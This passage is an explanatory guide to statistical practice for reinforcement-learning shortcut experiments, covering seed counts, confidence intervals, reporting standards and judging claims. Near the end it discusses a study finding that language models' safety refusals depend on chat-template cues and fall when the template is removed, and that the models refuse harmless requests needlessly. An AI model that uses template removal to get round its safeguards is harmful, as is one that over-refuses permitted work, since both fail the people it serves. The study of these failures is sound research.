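### Scores that vary continuously

Counting shortcut agents discards information if many agents follow the shortcut only some of the time. The researcher can instead analyse each agent's corner score, the share of disambiguating episodes in which it went to the corner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* provides three tools for scores like these. They were designed for benchmarks, where researchers often trained only a few agents per task and compared average or median scores without allowing for the small number of runs.

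The first is the bootstrap, which can give an interval for the average score in a cell or for the difference between two methods, just as it does for the midpoint. The paper's experiments suggest that an interval for a single task needs at least 20 to 30 runs to be reliable, so ten runs per cell are too few. Corazza and colleagues, who report averages with bootstrap intervals, meet this standard with 50 seeds.

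To see why, suppose the ten agents at k = 0.7 have these invented corner scores:

0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.98.

The average is 0.12, almost entirely because of the last agent. A bootstrap resample of ten runs, drawn from this cell with replacement, misses that agent 35% of the time, and its average is then only about 0.02. If the original experiment had not included such an agent, every resampled average would be close to zero, because the bootstrap can only redraw agents that are already in the sample.

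The second tool is the performance profile, a curve that gives the share of runs scoring above each possible cutoff τ. For n runs with scores x₁ to xₙ, it is

F(τ) = (number of runs with xᵢ > τ) / n.

When there are several tasks, the paper calculates this share for each one and averages the results. In a sweep, it is better to draw a separate profile for each k, because averaging across values of k would hide its effect.

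For the ten scores above, the profile falls to 0.1 as the cutoff rises from 0 to 0.05, then stays there until 0.98. One agent in ten therefore behaves very differently from the rest, and any criterion between 0.05 and 0.98 would count the same number of shortcut agents. If the profile sloped steadily down instead, the shortcut rate would depend on the criterion, and the researcher should report the rate for several criteria. A bootstrap can add an uncertainty band around the profile.

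The third tool, the interquartile mean, drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A few extreme runs affect it less than they affect the ordinary average, and it uses more of the data than the median, which depends on only the middle one or two scores. It is therefore useful for comparing the typical performance of two algorithms when a few lucky runs could otherwise decide the result.

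In shortcut experiments, those extreme runs may be the ones the researcher wants to find. Dropping the two lowest and two highest of the ten scores above leaves an interquartile mean of 0.03, which would be the same if the last agent had scored 0.06 instead of 0.98. In a large sample where every agent follows one rule completely, the interquartile mean is zero for any shortcut rate up to 25%.

It also distorts the shape of the curve. Suppose every agent in the main data set scores exactly 0 or 1.

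| k | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average corner score | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average rises over the whole range, but the interquartile mean goes from zero to its maximum between 0.7 and 0.9. Someone who saw only the interquartile mean might report a threshold, with agents never taking the shortcut at 0.7 and always taking it at 0.9. The interquartile mean is still suitable for scores on ordinary levels, where the researcher wants to know whether typical skill is similar at every k.

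The paper mentions the average of the worst quarter of runs as an alternative for researchers who care about bad outcomes. For corner scores, the worst runs are those with the highest scores. The two highest scores at k = 0.7 average about 0.5, which is a clear warning. But two agents that each went to the corner in half of their episodes would give the same average, so the researcher would still have to look at the individual runs to see what each agent did.

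## Reporting the experiment and judging other people's reports

To judge a sweep, readers need to know how many agents each result is based on and how the researcher chose what to show. Reinforcement learning papers have often left out one or both.

### From averages to individual runs

Jordan and colleagues point out that several highly cited papers from 2015 to 2018 used only one, three or five seeds per task. Henderson and colleagues showed in 2017 that five-run averages can easily suggest a false difference. In 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* urged researchers to publish intervals and score distributions.

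Patterson, Neumann and colleagues give the fullest recommendations in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They advise researchers to plot individual runs, show how much agents differ as well as how certain the average is, and report every trick that improves performance. They think that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few if the scores are very uneven.

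The number of runs still varies a great deal between studies. In lecture slides on evaluation, Wu (2024) writes that researchers usually do five or fewer because training is expensive, and warns that five are not enough. Among the recent studies described earlier, the number ranges from one run per shortcut strength (Yang and colleagues) to 80 or more per condition (Zhao and colleagues). These papers are not a random sample, so they don't show how many runs are typical.

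*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) clearly labels most of its training curves, stating that each setting had ten independent runs, that the line is the mean and that the shaded area is a 95% confidence interval. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that releasing code and documenting settings, seeds and data preparation has proven essential to progress in the field.

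### What "±" can mean

Suppose ten agents in the grid world reach the goal in these percentages of ordinary levels:

79, 83, 86, 88, 91, 91, 93, 95, 96, 98.

The average is 90%. A researcher could put three different numbers after it.

| Measure | Value | What it describes | With four times as many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 6.0 points | How much individual agents differ | Stays about the same |
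| Standard error | 1.9 points | How far the average of ten runs typically falls from the true average | Roughly halves |
| 95% confidence interval | ±4.3 points | A range of plausible values for the true average | Slightly more than halves |

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. To get the confidence interval, the researcher multiplies the standard error by a number from the t-distribution, which is 2.262 for ten runs and 4.303 for three.

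If a paper gives only "90 ± 6" for ten runs, the reader can't tell what the 6 represents, and that can change the conclusion. Suppose a second method scored "80 ± 6", also with ten runs. A t-test of the difference gives p ≈ 0.0015 if 6 is the standard deviation, p ≈ 0.016 if it is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, and p ≈ 0.25 if it is the standard error. In the last case, the two methods may not differ at all.

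Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors because they give low-confidence intervals. With ten runs and normally distributed scores, one standard error on either side of the average is only a 66% confidence interval, and with three runs it is a 58% interval. Readers who mistake these error bars for 95% intervals will see differences that the data don't support.

A confidence interval for the average is also little help in predicting how the next agent will score. For this purpose, Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, which covers a stated share of all the agents a method could produce, with a stated confidence. A researcher who assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution needs 46 runs to be 95% confident that the range from the lowest to the highest score covers at least 90% of future agents. With ten runs, the confidence is 26%.

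Even a correctly labelled interval can mislead if a few agents fail badly. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of runs of DQN, a widely used algorithm, scored very low on a small navigation task. One sample of ten runs included none of these failures, and four kinds of confidence interval calculated from it missed the true average. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals on this task.

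### What the report should contain

Small details can change an experiment's results, as Patterson and colleagues found when they tried to repeat a published one. The original paper compared two algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic and the older DDPG, on the simulated runner HalfCheetah, with five runs each. Patterson and colleagues followed the paper's description with 30 runs and got a lower average and a wider spread for Soft Actor-Critic. They then found that several examples in the original code began training with 10,000 random steps, which the paper hadn't mentioned. Adding these steps brought the average close to the published one.

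When other researchers repeated the experiment with 30 seeds, their results remained more spread out than the original ones until they kept only the best five seeds. That doesn't show that the original researchers selected their seeds, because both graphs shaded the area between the worst and best runs. For bell-shaped scores, this range is about 1.75 times as wide with 30 runs as with five.

With settings tuned for the task, DDPG also did much better in the rerun than in the original paper. It was at least competitive with Soft Actor-Critic when neither algorithm had the random steps.

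A report on an experiment that varies k and the seed should contain the following.

- The definition of k and every value tried. Studies measure strength in different ways, and the values left out of a report may be those with the smallest effects.
- The number of seeds in each cell and what a seed controls. If the seed sets only the initial weights and every agent trains on the same levels, the spread between runs leaves out the effect of the levels.
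- The outcome of every run. A table of 50 scores takes little space and lets readers look for separate clusters, try another criterion or repeat the analysis.
- Failed and excluded runs, with the reasons. Suppose that at k = 0.99 six of ten agents go to the corner, two go to the goal and two never learn to navigate. The shortcut rate is 60% of all runs but 75% of the skilled ones, so the report should give all three counts.
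- The criterion for a shortcut agent and the minimum level of skill, with a statement of when the researcher fixed them. A criterion chosen after seeing the scores can turn an unclear result into a clean one.
- The rules for tuning and stopping. These include the settings tried, the strengths and seeds used to choose between them, the length of training, and whether the researcher added runs after seeing results.
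- The number of test episodes per agent, separately from the number of agents. In one chart, Sun and colleagues average 10,000 journeys in each of five "independent trials". A reader has to find out whether each trial is a newly trained agent or another round of tests on the same one.
- The code, with the settings and software versions. The 10,000 random steps in the Soft Actor-Critic code are the kind of detail that a written description easily omits.

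If training breaks down in one run, Patterson and colleagues advise finding out why instead of dropping the run or replacing it with a new seed. The method under test may have caused the breakdown. Researchers who study rats in mazes often exclude animals that perform badly, partly because they have identified genes that cause failure at particular tasks. Patterson and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers have no such knowledge to justify excluding an agent.

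The report should also state the time limit on an episode. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm on a task where a car must climb a hill, with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter limits made the average look better and the agents look more alike, because they capped the worst scores. In the grid world, an agent that would reach the goal slowly could, under a short limit, reach neither the goal nor the corner.

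### A model results paragraph

The invented sweep from the previous section, with ten agents at each of five strengths, could lead to a paragraph like this:

> We trained ten agents at each of five values of k (0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0), where k is the share of training levels with the goal in the top-right corner. We chose these values in advance and tried no others. Each of the 50 runs had its own seed, which set the initial weights, the training levels and the sampled actions. All 50 agents passed our skill test by reaching the goal in at least 90% of ordinary levels, and we excluded no runs. We then tested each agent on 100 levels with the goal elsewhere and counted it as a shortcut agent if it went to the corner in more than half of them. We fixed this criterion before training. In order of increasing k, the counts were 0, 1, 4, 8 and 10 out of 10 (95% Wilson intervals: 0–28%, 2–40%,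 17–69%, 49–94% and 72–100%). A logistic curve fitted to all 50 runs reaches 50% at k = 0.82 (95% bootstrap interval 0.78–0.86). We cannot tell from these data whether the change is gradual or abrupt. The supplement contains every agent's score, the settings and the code.

A researcher could also have summarized the same data as "agents took the shortcut in 46 ± 43% of cases", where 46% is the average of the five shortcut rates and 43 points is their standard deviation. Both numbers reflect the researcher's choice of shortcut strengths more than the agents' behavior.

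### The dispute over cost

Suppose one training run of a language model takes 1,000 hours of processor time. Testing six shortcut strengths with ten seeds each would take 60,000 hours, and comparing two methods would take 120,000. Few groups could pay for that. If journals and conferences required it, only those groups could publish on the systems people use, and the evidence would come mainly from small mazes.

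Patterson and colleagues argue that limited resources don't excuse doing too few runs. If an animal laboratory can afford only one rat, they write, it must not run the planned experiment on that rat and must do different research. They say the same of a reinforcement learning researcher who lacks the resources for enough runs. Jordan and colleagues agree that a few seeds can't support a ranking of algorithms, but they doubt that the field will ever do the computing needed for reliable rankings. They estimate that the usual experiments would need at least 20 to 50 times as much computing.

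Repeats are necessary even when every run starts from the same trained weights, because the result can still change sign between seeds, as it did among Mendi and Bent's three. A researcher who believes the runs vary little has to show it with at least a few repeats.

The easiest remedy is to narrow the claim. Jordan and colleagues advise researchers to soften their rankings and to present such results as demonstrations of what can happen. For example, "Method A reduces shortcut learning" would become "in one run of each method at k = 0.99, the agent trained with method A went to the goal and the other went to the corner". The narrower claim is accurate and may still be worth publishing, especially if nobody has seen the behaviour in such a large model before.

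Another option is to run the full sweep on a small model and only a few runs on the large one. Fast simulation sometimes makes this unnecessary. Sun and colleagues simulated 4,096 environments at once and trained a navigation policy for microscopic robots in under ten minutes, while an earlier group had needed 45 hours of training on real hardware. A 60-run sweep would take ten hours at ten minutes per run, compared with 16 weeks at 45 hours per run. Fast simulation helps less when most of the training time is spent updating a large network.

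A researcher who has time for only some repeats can concentrate them at a few shortcut strengths. One run at each of six strengths, plus three more at each of two strengths chosen beforehand, makes 12 runs instead of 60. The four runs at each chosen strength allow a rough comparison between the two, and the single runs show whether anything unexpected happens at the other strengths.

Jordan and colleagues propose asking how a method works instead of which method performs best. Of 144 reinforcement learning papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, leaving out theoretical work, 91% compared the performance of methods and only 35% had experiments designed to explain how a method works. A performance comparison can show which method did best without showing why, so its result may be of little use in a new task.

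To illustrate the alternative, they varied the size of a bonus that rewards an agent for trying unfamiliar actions. The grid had a nearby goal worth 5 and a more distant one worth 10. When the bonus was too small, agents tended to settle for the nearby goal. When it was largest, agents practically ignored both goals until the bonus had faded. Testing only one bonus size would have shown only whether the method worked at that size.

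That experiment used 100 runs per setting in a tiny grid, so it doesn't prove that explanatory experiments need little compute. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments aren't always easier to analyse statistically. An explanation found in a single large run may apply only to that agent. The stricter side therefore has the better argument about comparative claims.

### Judging a published claim

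The reader should first restate the claim precisely, because different claims need different evidence. "The model learned the shortcut" is about one agent, "this training produces shortcut agents" is about frequency, "our method prevents it" is about the difference between two methods, and "the shortcut appears above k = 0.9" is about shortcut strength. Papers that propose a remedy usually claim both that the new method can succeed and that the old one consistently fails. Patterson and colleagues point out that one working setting is enough to show the first, but showing the second takes a search over many settings and seeds.

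The next check is whether the test could have detected the shortcut. This requires episodes in which the shortcut and the intended goal lead to different behavior, skilled agents, and a suitable baseline. If any of these is missing, the claim is unsupported no matter how many seeds were run.

The reader can count the trained agents in each relevant cell and ignore the number of test episodes. If three of three agents took the shortcut, the lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval is only 44%, and for five of five it is 57%.

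Next, the reader should check for selection, such as missing shortcut strengths, seeds or runs, or a standard method that the researchers tuned less carefully than their own. The reader should also check whether they formed the hypothesis before or after seeing the results. A suspicious choice doesn't make the claim false, but until someone repeats the result, the reader should treat it as a reason for a new experiment.

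The table shows what a claim that passes these checks can support.

| Evidence | Standing of the claim | What the reader can accept |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at one strength | Shown once | This training can produce a shortcut agent |
| One agent at each of several strengths | Suggestive | Strength may matter, but the position of a threshold is uncertain |
| Several seeds at one strength, all reported | Repeated at one strength | A rough shortcut rate there, with its interval |
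| Several seeds at each of several strengths, with a trend too large to blame on chance | Holds across strengths and seeds | How reliance changes with k for this task and training method |

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) make a claim in *DeShortcut-Align* that shows how the procedure works outside mazes. They studied language models with 7 and 14 billion parameters that had learned to refuse harmful requests. They argue that the models rely partly on the template, the fixed text and markers that surround a user's message. When they removed the template and left the request unchanged, the models' safety scores fell.

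This is the right kind of test because it removes the cue but keeps the intended reason for refusing. A reader would also want to know how the models behaved without the template before safety training, and whether removing the template made them worse at ordinary tasks. If it did, some of the drop in refusals could reflect general confusion instead of a learned shortcut. With those controls, one model would be enough to show that safety training can create this dependence on the template.

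Liu and colleagues also report that the model relies on the template for about the first 40 training steps, then on alarming words such as "exploit" until about step 100, after which the training signal fades. The order and timing of these stages could change with the seed, so this claim needs several training runs to support it.

Removing the template makes the model less safe, and their remedy reduces that loss of safety by "up to 72%". This is the best of several results, so the reader should look for the others. The remedy also lowers needless refusals by more than 58%, which could mean a fall from 50% of harmless requests to 21%, or from 5% to about 2%. To show that the remedy works across shortcut strengths and seeds, researchers would have to vary how often the template accompanies refusals in training, and train several models with and without the remedy at each strength.
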